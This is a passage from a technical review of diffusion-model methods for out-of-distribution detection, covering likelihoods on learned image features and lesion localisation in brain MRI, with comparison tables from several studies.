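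One argument for using learned features is that the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. A slight shift changes most of a photograph's pixel values, while pictures of different objects can have similar colours and brightness. A model of pixels therefore groups images by colour, brightness and texture, whereas a model of features can group them by what they show, provided that the features capture it.

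### From images to feature vectors

Ding and colleagues' detector works as follows:

1. Run every familiar image through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector z of between 384 and 2,560 numbers. The encoder itself does not change.
2. Train a diffusion model on these vectors. The noise goes onto the features, and the network that removes it is small.
3. Encode a new image, follow the probability-flow ODE from its vector to noise, and compute log p(z). Flag the image if the result is low.

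If the encoder is a classifier, the detector can instead compute log p(z | c), where c is the class the encoder predicts. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained detector processes about 1,500 vectors per second. This takes far less compute than calculating likelihoods on pixels.

### Results on ImageNet and tissue images

The main benchmark uses ImageNet as the familiar dataset and four other collections as the unfamiliar ones, including textures and photographs of plant and animal species. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of the encoders. The ViM detector combines a classifier's features with its outputs, so it needs labels.

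| Encoder | Trained with labels | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Likelihood given class | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Swin | yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | yes | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50d | yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 | – | – |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.873 | – | – |
| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 | – | – |

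On ViT features, the unconditional likelihood beat the other methods that use no labels, and the class-conditional likelihood matched the best of nine classifier-based detectors. But ViT was the most favourable of the six supervised encoders. On the other five, a nearest-neighbour search did better than the unconditional likelihood.

Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d do badly because their feature vectors are long and lopsided. That can't explain why DeiT scores 0.829 and ViT 0.952, since the two have the same architecture and equally long vectors. The difference must come from how the encoders were trained.

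The original failure can return on learned features. With features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, the diffusion likelihood scored 0.414 for ImageNet against the species photographs, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nearest neighbours also scored below 0.5 on that pair.

The encoder mattered just as much on tissue images, where the familiar images had no tumour and the unfamiliar ones did. The likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884 and 0.608 with the same two encoders.

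### When low density is the best possible score

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a theoretical defence of likelihood. If p is the density of the familiar data and q that of the unfamiliar data, a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best possible detector score is the ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

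If the unfamiliar data are uniform, q(x) is constant, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) is highest where p(x) is lowest. Ranking inputs by low density then gives the highest AUROC any detector could reach. Bishop had already used the uniform assumption to justify a threshold on density, and Järve and colleagues extend the argument to the whole ranking.

The assumption excludes the cases that cause trouble. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like random noise, to which Glow already gave a very low likelihood. House numbers occupy a tiny part of that space, so the theorem does not cover them. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, where the unfamiliar data have a quarter of the variance, the logarithm of the ratio is

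log r(x) = −1.5 · ‖x‖² + constant

The best detector therefore flags the shortest vectors. These have the highest density under the familiar distribution, so a detector that flags low density ranks vectors in exactly the reverse of the best order.

The theorem applies to features only if the encoder spreads unfamiliar images evenly over the region that familiar features occupy. Järve and colleagues do not test this. They suspect that there is always a transformation of the data that makes the unfamiliar part uniform, but constructing it would require knowing how the unfamiliar data are distributed.

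### Exact and prior likelihoods

Järve and colleagues trained diffusion models on the 512 features of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier trained on the familiar dataset's labels. They compared the exact likelihood, which is the usual one from the probability-flow ODE, with the prior likelihood. The prior likelihood is only the first term of the exact likelihood, the Gaussian density of the point where the ODE's path ends, without the volume correction.

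The table includes a Gaussian that treats the features as independent. "Near" and "far" describe how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar images | Exact | Prior | Simple Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
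| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the exact likelihood computed on features scored 0.933 and the prior likelihood 0.939, whereas likelihoods computed on pixels scored below 0.1. Using features removed the inversion, but nearest neighbours did better than either likelihood in every row of the table.

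In one experiment, after 59 of 2,000 passes through the data, the prior likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images had begun to separate, while the exact likelihoods still overlapped completely. By the end of training, both likelihoods separated the two sets. Järve and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to diffusion models learning to remove strong noise before faint noise.

The prior likelihood measures how far the path ends from the centre of the noise distribution, not the density of the feature vector. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that the learned path is useful than that likelihood is.

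On ImageNet-200 the simple Gaussian beat both likelihoods. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or not trained enough for 200 classes. A third score, which uses the labels, did better on this dataset, at 0.809 for near and 0.857 for far images. To compute it, they add the strongest noise to the features and compare the denoising errors for the classifier's five most likely classes. An image counts as unfamiliar if no class gives a clearly smaller error than the others.

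### Combining several encoders

An encoder can make some differences between images easy to detect and hide others. Bhuyan therefore combines three encoders: CLIP, which learned to match images with text, DINOv2, and a ResNet-50. The detector, EncMin2L, works in four steps:

1. Train two diffusion models per encoder, one on the raw features and one on features rescaled to the same spread.
2. Convert each likelihood of a new image into the share of familiar validation images that have a lower one.
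3. Take the smaller of the two shares for each encoder. Because the smaller of two shares tends to be low even for familiar images, convert it again in the same way.
4. Use the smallest of the three results as the score, and flag the image if it is very small.

The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. For each encoder, it gives results for one of the two diffusion models. The last column uses copies of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise.

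| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP likelihood | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 likelihood | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 likelihood | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| DINOv2 nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each encoder has a weakness that another makes up for, and the combination has none on these three tests. Some weaknesses can be found without unfamiliar data. Blurring familiar images and adding noise lowered the average log-likelihood by 4,171 for ResNet-50 but by only 81 for DINOv2. The small drop for DINOv2 correctly indicated that it would miss damage.

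Bhuyan proves that, at any threshold, using the smallest score catches at least as many unfamiliar images as the best single encoder. But it raises more false alarms. Three independent tests that each flag 5% of familiar images will together flag about 14%, so the threshold has to be stricter. In the table, EncMin2L scores below the best single encoder in every column. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, it scored 0.806 against SVHN, while CLIP alone scored 0.903.

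A nearest-neighbour search on DINOv2 features beat the combination on SVHN and CIFAR-100. It also detected damaged images far better than the diffusion likelihood on the same encoder. Combining nearest-neighbour scores from the three encoders would show whether the diffusion models are needed, but Bhuyan did not do this.

Bhuyan also argues that detectors working on pixels can't pick up the class structure that separates datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That claim is too strong. Most of these detectors do score poorly on that pair, and detectors using the best encoders are clearly ahead, but EigenScore and DUO reached about 0.88 with diffusion models trained only on unlabelled CIFAR-10 pixels. That is about as good as the prior likelihood of Järve and colleagues, which scored 0.885 on features learned from CIFAR-10's labels. Bhuyan measured how strongly the likelihoods vary with class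 only for the encoder-based models, so the argument lacks a direct comparison with pixels.

### Whether a better density model helps

Barkley and colleagues compared a diffusion-based detector with a single Gaussian fitted to the same features, this time including the correlations between them. The Gaussian's score is the Mahalanobis distance

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the familiar features. Ranking images by this distance is the same as ranking them by low density under the Gaussian, so this too is a likelihood detector.

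They tested three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. With the largest, the Gaussian scored 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.970 against CIFAR-100. The diffusion-based detector, which measures the score and curvature of the density, scored 0.969 on both. On two sets of images similar to ImageNet-200, the difference between the two methods' average AUROC shrank from 0.093 with the smallest encoder to 0.005 with the largest, where both scored about 0.88. Järve and colleagues' exact likelihood averaged 0.522 on the same two sets with ResNet-18 features.

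The same pattern appeared in text. With features from a four-billion-parameter language model, the Gaussian scored 0.903 and the diffusion detector 0.900 on a set of requests to a virtual assistant, which suggests that even a likelihood as crude as the Gaussian's can work when the encoder is good.

Studies disagree on whether fitting the familiar data more closely improves detection. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with randomly varied settings on DINOv2 features, and the models that gave familiar validation images higher likelihoods also detected unfamiliar images better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for ResNet-50 features. They fitted a mixture with one Gaussian per ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a plain one that doesn't reflect the shape of the data.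 The fit got worse, but detection steadily improved.

An example from the same paper shows how both can happen. The familiar data are a Gaussian centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Flagging points with low density under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives 0.92, because it ranks points by how far right they lie. But if the unfamiliar data were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the true distribution's would stay at 0.86. A wrong model can therefore outperform the true distribution on particular unfamiliar data, but choosing such a model requires knowing which data to expect.

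### What the encoder already knows

The encoder adds information that a diffusion model trained on unlabelled pixels lacks. Järve and colleagues' ResNet-18 was trained on the familiar dataset's labels. Ding and colleagues' ViT was trained on a much larger labelled version of ImageNet, which may include some of the benchmark's unfamiliar kinds of object. DINOv2 was trained without labels, but on 142 million images. A comparison with detectors that use only the familiar images is therefore uneven, as it is for DDPM-OOD, which uses LPIPS.

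DINO and MAE are a fairer test, because both learned without labels from ImageNet, the familiar dataset. DINO learns to give different crops of the same photograph similar features, and likelihoods computed on its features averaged 0.872. MAE learns to restore missing pixels, which is closer to what a pixel model does, and likelihoods on its features averaged only 0.638. The encoder therefore doesn't need outside data, but it has to learn from a task that favours content over fine detail. ImageNet is large and varied, however, and a small medical dataset might not be enough to train such an encoder.

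Training an encoder on labels can also remove information that a detector needs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because the task never required the network to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537. A better density model can't recover a difference that the encoder has discarded. Even with the largest DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images scored below 0.95 on one difficult set of images.

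### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection. An invertible function f can describe the same data in new coordinates without losing any information, but it changes the density:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every square has the same density if we measure side length. If we measure area instead, a square with side 0.2 has density 2.5 and one with side 0.8 has density 0.625, so the larger square looks more unusual even though the squares have not changed.

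Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate by different amounts in different places can produce almost any ranking of the points by density, even when the model of the data is perfect. The same problem affects the two-sided typicality test and learned features that contain only meaningful information, because one can stretch those features too. Moving from pixels to features can improve the ranking, but it can't make density a neutral measure of how unusual an image is.

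Some defenders of likelihood accept that density-based detection depends on the space. Järve and colleagues claim only that some spaces suit it, and that learned features seem to be among them. Ding and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of features as a limitation.

Zhang and colleagues' argument about estimation error supports a stronger reply, that if CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, a house number's true density under CIFAR-10 is zero in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 would give every image nonzero density. But that density would be minute for house numbers, so a change of coordinates would have to stretch the space extremely unevenly to reverse the ranking.

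Bhuyan's results suggest that estimation error matters in practice. Rescaling each feature by a constant divides every density by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by true density. But for ResNet-50 features, rescaling raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.697 to 0.770. The difference must come from how well the diffusion models learned the two versions of the features.

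Le Lan and Dinh recommend replacing the density with the ratio of two densities, one for familiar data and one for a chosen background. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, so their ratio stays the same. Flagging low density is the special case in which the background is uniform, which Järve and colleagues' proof also assumes. But what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates, so choosing an encoder amounts to making an assumption about the unfamiliar images. Using pixels means assuming that these images resemble random noise, while using DINOv2 features means assuming that they differ from familiar images in content. The latter assumption suits CIFAR-100 but not blurred copies of familiar photographs.

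## Finding lesions in medical scans

Most of the detectors described so far give a whole image one score. That can show that a scan is unusual, but a doctor also needs to know where to look, so lesion detectors score every pixel. The usual approach is to train a diffusion model on scans of healthy people, add noise to a patient's scan and restore it. The result should look like the same patient without the disease. If x is the scan and x̂ the restored version, the anomaly map, in the notation of *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* (2024), is essentially

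a = |x − x̂|

and large values mark possible lesions. Training requires no outlines of lesions, which take experts a long time to draw, and one model could in principle detect any disease that changes the image.

So far these detectors work well only on large lesions. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) tested eight methods. The best reached an overlap of 0.65 with brain tumours, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.11 with small areas of damaged white matter. *MIRTO* (Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, 2026) found that three newer detectors located more than 91% of large tumour regions but at most 12 of 165 small ones.

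### Measuring overlap

Most of these tests use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain. The same scanner can produce several kinds of image. T1 images show anatomy clearly, T2 images make fluid and many lesions bright, and FLAIR images darken the fluid so that the lesions stand out. BraTS, the usual test set, contains scans of brain tumour patients in which experts have outlined the tumours. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, often one cubic millimetre in size.

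To compare an anomaly map with an outline, one picks a threshold and flags every voxel above it. If P voxels are flagged, G belong to the lesion and T are in both groups, the Dice score is

Dice = 2T / (P + G)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Average precision, here the typical share of flagged voxels that belong to a lesion, avoids choosing a threshold.

Both measures depend heavily on lesion size. Suppose a brain has 1.4 million voxels, and a detector catches 90% of lesion voxels but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. For a tumour of 92,000 voxels, about the median in the BraTS scans that Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee used, the Dice score is 0.88. For a lesion of 1,000 voxels it is 0.11, because about 14,000 false alarms far outnumber the 900 correct voxels. The AUROC would be nearly 0.95 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a map is usable.

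Discarding small lesions can raise the Dice score. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee show that deleting a flagged region improves the score whenever the lesion's share of that region is below half the current score. At a score of 0.54, for example, deleting a region that is one-quarter lesion improves the score, even if that region was the only sign of a second tumour.

Many papers report the Dice score at the threshold that gives the highest score on the test scans. Finding that threshold requires the correct lesion outlines, which a hospital would not have for new scans, so it would have to fix the threshold beforehand.

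### Too little noise or too much

The model restores the lesion along with everything else if too little noise is added to the scan. Too much noise causes it to change healthy anatomy, so the anomaly map shows high values throughout the brain.

A simple model shows how this trade-off arises. Suppose that healthy brains vary around an average brain in many independent directions, and that the variation in each direction is Gaussian with variance v. After adding noise of variance σ², the ideal denoiser keeps on average a share v/(v + σ²) of any departure from the average brain. The anomaly map gets the rest:

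share in the map = σ² / (v + σ²)

The formula is the same whether the departure comes from a lesion or from healthy anatomy, so only v can distinguish them. In the table, healthy brains are assumed to vary a lot in ordinary anatomy (v = 1) and very little in the direction of the lesion (v = 0.01).

| Noise variance σ² | Share of the lesion in the map | Share of healthy anatomy in the map |
|---|---|---|
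| 0.001 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |

The middle setting works well here because the two variances are far apart. If a lesion resembles normal variation, the variances are close together and no noise level helps. Frotscher and colleagues suspect this is a real limit, since subtle lesions often look like normal anatomy.

### Simplex noise

AnoDDPM (Wyatt, Leach and colleagues, 2022), an early detector of this type, restores each scan from a single noise level. Wyatt and colleagues observed that it fails to capture larger anomalies when it uses ordinary Gaussian noise. The simple model provides a possible explanation. Healthy brains probably vary more in their broad features than in fine ones, so v is larger in the directions where a large lesion lies, and removing the lesion takes strong noise. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so noise strong enough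 to remove the lesion also erases the fine anatomy.

AnoDDPM therefore uses simplex noise, which is made of smooth random blobs of several sizes. *Unsupervised Detection of Fetal Brain Anomalies using Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) uses six layers of noise, starting at a frequency of 2⁻⁶, with each layer 0.8 times as strong as the one before. The first layer has blobs roughly 64 pixels across. If the frequency doubles from layer to layer, as is usual, the last has blobs about 2 pixels across and is about a third as strong as the first. Most of the noise is therefore at the scale of large lesions. Changing the starting frequency changes the size of lesion that the detector targets.

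Wyatt and colleagues reported that simplex noise improved the Dice score by 25.5% and the AUROC by 7.4% on T1 scans of 22 patients with tumours. It did better than both Gaussian noise and f-AnoGAN, an older method based on a different kind of generative model. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (Roy, Dorent and Burgos, 2026) compared simplex and Gaussian noise in a much larger test, using FLAIR slices from BraTS. Simplex noise again did better, raising the best possible Dice score from 0.367 to 0.631 on large tumours and from 0.318 to 0.515 on medium ones.

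Simplex noise helps detection by covering the lesion, not by restoring scans more accurately. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), it gave AnoDDPM its best detection result, an AUROC of 0.708, even though it left visible artefacts on both healthy and abnormal scans and restored healthy scans clearly worse than Gaussian noise did.

*Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that simplex noise is generated by a procedure and isn't described by any random process of the usual kind. A network trained with it is still a denoiser for many noise levels, but its output no longer estimates the score, and the likelihood formulas don't apply. Graham and colleagues also found that simplex noise made AnoDDPM worse at recognising whole images as out-of-distribution, and replaced it with Gaussian noise.

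### Steering the restoration with a classifier

Another way to protect healthy anatomy is to avoid random noise altogether. *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2022), by Wolleb and colleagues, follows a deterministic path from the scan to an intermediate noise level L and then back. Without any steering, this would return the scan almost unchanged, lesion included. On the way back, however, a classifier C pushes the image towards the class "healthy". In the usual form of this technique, each step replaces the predicted noise with

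ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log C(healthy | x_t)

The gradient gives the pixel changes that would make the classifier more confident that the scan is healthy, and s sets their strength. Since only the classifier moves the image off its original path, the changes should fall mainly on the lesion.

Wolleb and colleagues describe the choice of L and s as crucial to the same trade-off, here between preserving detail and giving the model enough freedom to remove the disease from the image.

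This method needs more information than AnoDDPM. The diffusion model trains on both healthy and diseased subjects, and the classifier needs a label for each scan, though no lesion outlines. The classifier also has to work on noised scans, as *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Generation and Anomaly Detection in Brain Images* (2023) notes, so an ordinary diagnostic classifier won't do. Classifier-free guidance trains the diffusion model on the labels and needs no separate classifier, but the model must still be able to tell healthy from diseased in noised images. With either approach, the steering is likely to work best for diseases like those in the training set, so the detection is not fully unsupervised.

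### Restoring only part of the scan

If noise is added to only part of a scan, the model can use the rest to guide the restoration. The patched diffusion model of Behrendt and colleagues adds noise to one patch of a slice at a time. *Rethinking Medical Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2024) explains that seeing the clean surroundings encourages the network to use the wider context. This method raised the Dice score on BraTS tumours from 0.407 for whole-slice diffusion to 0.490. On multiple sclerosis lesions, which are much smaller, the score rose from 0.064 to 0.104, which is still poor.

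Pinaya and colleagues apply their diffusion model to a compressed version of the scan, made up of features that another network has learned. The model replaces abnormal features with normal ones, then converts the result back to an image. According to *Patch2Loc*, this method was impressive on head CT but did not beat the same group's earlier method on brain MRI.

AutoDDPM, by Bercea and colleagues, first makes a rough restoration of the scan to find suspicious regions. It then fills in those regions again at a lower noise level, guided by the surrounding tissue, and keeps the rest of the original scan. THOR, a later method by the same group, uses implicit guidance, which steers the restoration with the scan itself and needs no classifier.

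Roy and colleagues compared these methods using the same network architecture for each. They trained on FLAIR slices from 234 healthy people and tested on 819 slices with large tumours and 1,156 with medium ones, using one slice per patient for each tumour size. They also tested on PET scans, which show how much sugar the brain consumes, after artificially halving the signal in the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects. The table gives the best possible Dice scores and the speed on the PET scans.

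| Method | Large tumours | Medium tumours | Simulated Alzheimer's, PET | Slices per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.252 | 2.1 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.409 | 2.5 |
| AutoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.098 | 1.2 |
| THOR, simplex noise | 0.626 | 0.503 | 0.430 | 2.1 |
| Roy and colleagues | 0.723 | 0.638 | 0.657 | 2.8 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.686 | 0.669 | 0.473 | 296.7 |
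| Variational autoencoder | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.619 | 535.4 |
| IterMask2 | 0.787 | 0.710 | 0.401 | 108.7 |

With Gaussian noise, finding and refilling suspicious regions clearly helps on tumours but makes results much worse on PET. This may be because the method doesn't flag a faint, widespread loss of signal as suspicious, and so copies it back from the original. THOR's guidance makes almost no difference compared with AnoDDPM using the same kind of noise. The type of noise matters more in these tests than either refinement.

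### Estimating the lesion and the healthy scan together

Roy and colleagues treat the location of the lesion as an unknown quantity and estimate it along with the healthy scan. Each pixel gets a value m between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the healthy scan should match the patient's scan y at that pixel, and a value near 0 releases it from that requirement. At each noise level, the method looks for a healthy scan x and a mask m that make the following quantity small:

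‖x − x̂‖² / 2r² + ‖m · (y − x)‖² / 2r² − Σ log m + penalties on m

Here x̂ is the diffusion model's current restoration, and r is the expected size of the error at that noise level. The first term keeps x plausible as a healthy brain, and the second keeps it close to the patient's scan. The logarithm stops the method from setting m to zero everywhere. One of the penalties discourages neighbouring pixels from having different values, because lesions are usually connected areas.

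If we ignore the penalties, the best mask value for a pixel where the two scans differ by d is r/|d|, where r is the expected error, or close to 1 if |d| is below r. A pixel that differs by four times the expected error gets a value of about 0.25. The mask therefore works like a reconstruction error relative to the model's uncertainty, and it serves directly as the anomaly map.

The method runs through 150 noise levels and makes 75 small random adjustments to x and m at each. It outperformed the other diffusion methods on every test in the table. Removing the mask reduced the Dice score on large tumours from 0.723 to zero, because the model then reproduced the lesion. Removing the penalty on differences between neighbours reduced the score to 0.466. Some of the method's lead over the other diffusion methods may therefore come from smoothness, since their maps are plain differences between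 two images.

### Score norms for each patch

*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* also locates lesions, but without restoring the scan. It splits the score of a three-dimensional brain scan into patches and measures the score's norm in each patch at several noise levels. A normalizing flow then estimates how likely these norms are, given the patch's position and a summary of the whole scan, so a patch can count as anomalous because it doesn't fit the rest of the scan.

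The training set had 1,320 brain scans of typically developing children, and the test set had 165 more with simulated lesions. The other diffusion methods in the table used the same diffusion model.

| Method | Share of lesions found | Share of flagged regions that touch a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Score norms per patch | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Partial noising, as in AnoDDPM but with Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.17 |
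| Checkerboard masking, as in LMD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The difference in false alarms is striking, and the method is about ten times as fast as repeated denoising. But the conditions were favourable. The lesions came from a simulator, and the experimenters brightened them by a factor of 1.5. They also chose the threshold separately for each method and scan to best match the true outline. A flagged region counts as correct if it touches a lesion at a single voxel, which helps this method because it tends to flag areas larger than the lesions. Real lesions with a threshold fixed in advance would be a much harder test.

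### Denoising autoencoders and brightness

Simpler methods often match or beat diffusion models at this task. One is the denoising autoencoder, which removes noise in a single step. Kascenas and colleagues compared it with diffusion models on head MRI and CT, using Gaussian noise, simplex noise and a coarse noise made of larger blobs. *A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) reports that coarse noise worked best and that the autoencoder, with the right noise, detected lesions better than the diffusion models, although the diffusion models produced more convincing healthy brains.

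In Roy and colleagues' table, the denoising autoencoder beats all the earlier diffusion methods on tumours and runs more than a hundred times as fast as AnoDDPM. The new Bayesian method beats the autoencoder on large tumours but not on medium ones. In the comparison that accompanied the patched diffusion model, however, a denoising autoencoder scored 0.371 on tumours, while whole-slice diffusion scored 0.407.

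Meissen and colleagues flagged the brightest parts of FLAIR scans, without training a model, and got better Dice scores than several trained detectors on both tumours and multiple sclerosis. Tumours and the swelling around them are bright on FLAIR, so a method that responds only to brightness can do well without a model of healthy brains. The same problem arose with the satellite images, where average brightness detected clouds better than a diffusion model did. Roy and colleagues tested on FLAIR but did not include a brightness threshold, so their results don't show how much the trained models add beyond brightness.

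Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee did compare their detectors with brightness alone. The detectors used T2 scans, where fluid is bright too, and brightness on those scans was a poor guide to lesions. The three detectors that measure a difference from a restored scan beat it by 0.44 to 0.46 in Dice when every method produced the same volume of false alarms. Brightness on FLAIR images of the same patients beat all three detectors in AUROC, computed for each patient and then averaged, but never in Dice. Much of the advantage of FLAIR brightness thus comes from the choice of image.

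Another simple baseline for finding the slices of a scan that contain a tumour measures only the area of the brain in each slice. It works because tumours often appear in slices near the middle of the head, where the brain is largest. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.884, while the three detectors scored between 0.887 and 0.907. A good result on this task can therefore reflect anatomy as much as disease.

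### Tumours, strokes and smaller lesions

Frotscher and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, covering eight methods, two of them closely related to diffusion. They trained each method on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people and set the thresholds using separate patients with the same kinds of disease.

ANDi is a diffusion model that finds lesions without producing a restored scan. It measures the error of single denoising steps at several noise levels and combines the errors for each pixel with a geometric mean, which favours pixels with large errors at every level. For example, errors of 0.09 at three levels have a geometric mean of 0.09. Errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81 have a geometric mean of only 0.04, although their ordinary average is about three times that of the first set.

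Disyre replaces the noise with artificial lesions. It generates random shapes, alters the texture and brightness inside them, and trains a network to undo the changes gradually, as a diffusion model removes noise. These artificial lesions resemble what the detector has to remove more closely than simplex noise does.

The table compares them with two methods that use features from networks trained on ImageNet photographs. FAE reconstructs the features, and PatchCore measures their distance to the nearest healthy example. The table lists Dice scores at thresholds fixed in advance.

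| Lesions and type of scan | Disyre | ANDi | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.645 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.372 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.437 | 0.321 |
| Stroke, T1, scanners seen in training | 0.432 | 0.281 | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Stroke, T1, other scanners | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| White matter damage, T1 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

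Disyre did best overall and ANDi second, but FAE was clearly better on tumours in T1 scans. One of the benchmark's authors also developed ANDi, though the team invited the developers of the other methods to check their code. Every method did badly on multiple sclerosis and white matter damage, as expected given how lesion size affects Dice.

IterMask2's scores show how hard it is to compare results between papers. The method had the top score in Roy and colleagues' table, 0.787 on large tumours, but in this benchmark it scored 0.257 on tumours in T2 scans. The first test used only FLAIR slices with sizeable tumours, and the best possible threshold. The second used whole scans and a threshold fixed beforehand.

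Training on more scans from healthy people hardly improved detection. When Frotscher and colleagues used only 92 scans, about 3% of the full set, all but one of the methods they retrained had almost the same Dice scores as with the full set. This fits the simple model of the trade-off, in which lesions are hard to detect because they overlap with normal variation, and would remain so even if the healthy distribution were learned perfectly.

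### False alarms in healthy people

A screening tool would mostly be used on healthy people, so false alarms matter at least as much as missed lesions. Frotscher and colleagues applied the same thresholds to healthy brains. PatchCore wrongly flagged 0.03% of voxels on scans from a familiar type of scanner and 1.8% on scans from older, weaker machines. Disyre's rate rose only from 0.04% to 0.08%, while IterMask2's rose from 1.7% to 16%.

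False alarms also rose with age for every method, presumably because normal ageing changes the brain in ways that resemble disease. All eight methods flagged more voxels in men than in women. The methods that detected lesions best tended to show smaller differences.

Frotscher and colleagues conclude that none of the eight is accurate and robust enough for clinical use. Their benchmark and that of Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee both use archived research scans, so neither tests how such a tool would affect radiologists' work.

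A hospital could at least limit the false alarms in advance. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee used 24 patients with known lesion outlines to choose a threshold at which no more than 10% of new scans should have over 20 cm³ of false alarms. On the test patients, the share was 3% to 10%, compared with 16% to 30% with an ordinary threshold, but the Dice score fell by 0.05 to 0.12. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration patients, and with 24 patients per set it fails for about three sets in ten.

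### How the evaluation changes the winner

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee mainly wanted to find out how much the ranking of detectors depends on the evaluation. They trained four detectors on healthy T2 scans from two London hospitals and tested them on 312 BraTS patients. Two, cDDPM and UCCD, are diffusion models that receive a compact encoding of the patient's scan while they denoise, which helps preserve the scan's normal brightness and anatomy. UCCD's encoder learns to ignore features of the anomaly. REFLECT, which was trained on artificial damage, uses a method related to diffusion to turn a compressed abnormal slice into a healthy one in a single step. AnomalyDINO measures how far a scan's DINOv2 features are from those of healthy scans.

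The table gives the AUROC for voxels and two Dice scores computed at thresholds meant to allow 20 cm³ of false alarms on average. One Dice score averages the patients' scores, and the other pools the voxels of all patients.

| Method | AUROC | Dice, average of patients | Dice, voxels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 0.932 | 0.497 | 0.568 |
| UCCD | 0.865 | 0.539 | 0.548 |
| cDDPM | 0.873 | 0.519 | 0.536 |
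| AnomalyDINO | 0.832 | 0.166 | 0.208 |

REFLECT ranks first or third depending on the averaging method. Pooling favours it by giving more weight to large tumours, which REFLECT outlines better. UCCD leads cDDPM at the chosen thresholds, but it also produced more false alarms there, averaging 18.9 cm³ against 12.9 cm³. When the two produced equal volumes of false alarms, their Dice scores differed by 0.001. Adding T1 scans to the training data of all four methods moved REFLECT from 0.042 behind UCCD to 0.100 ahead.

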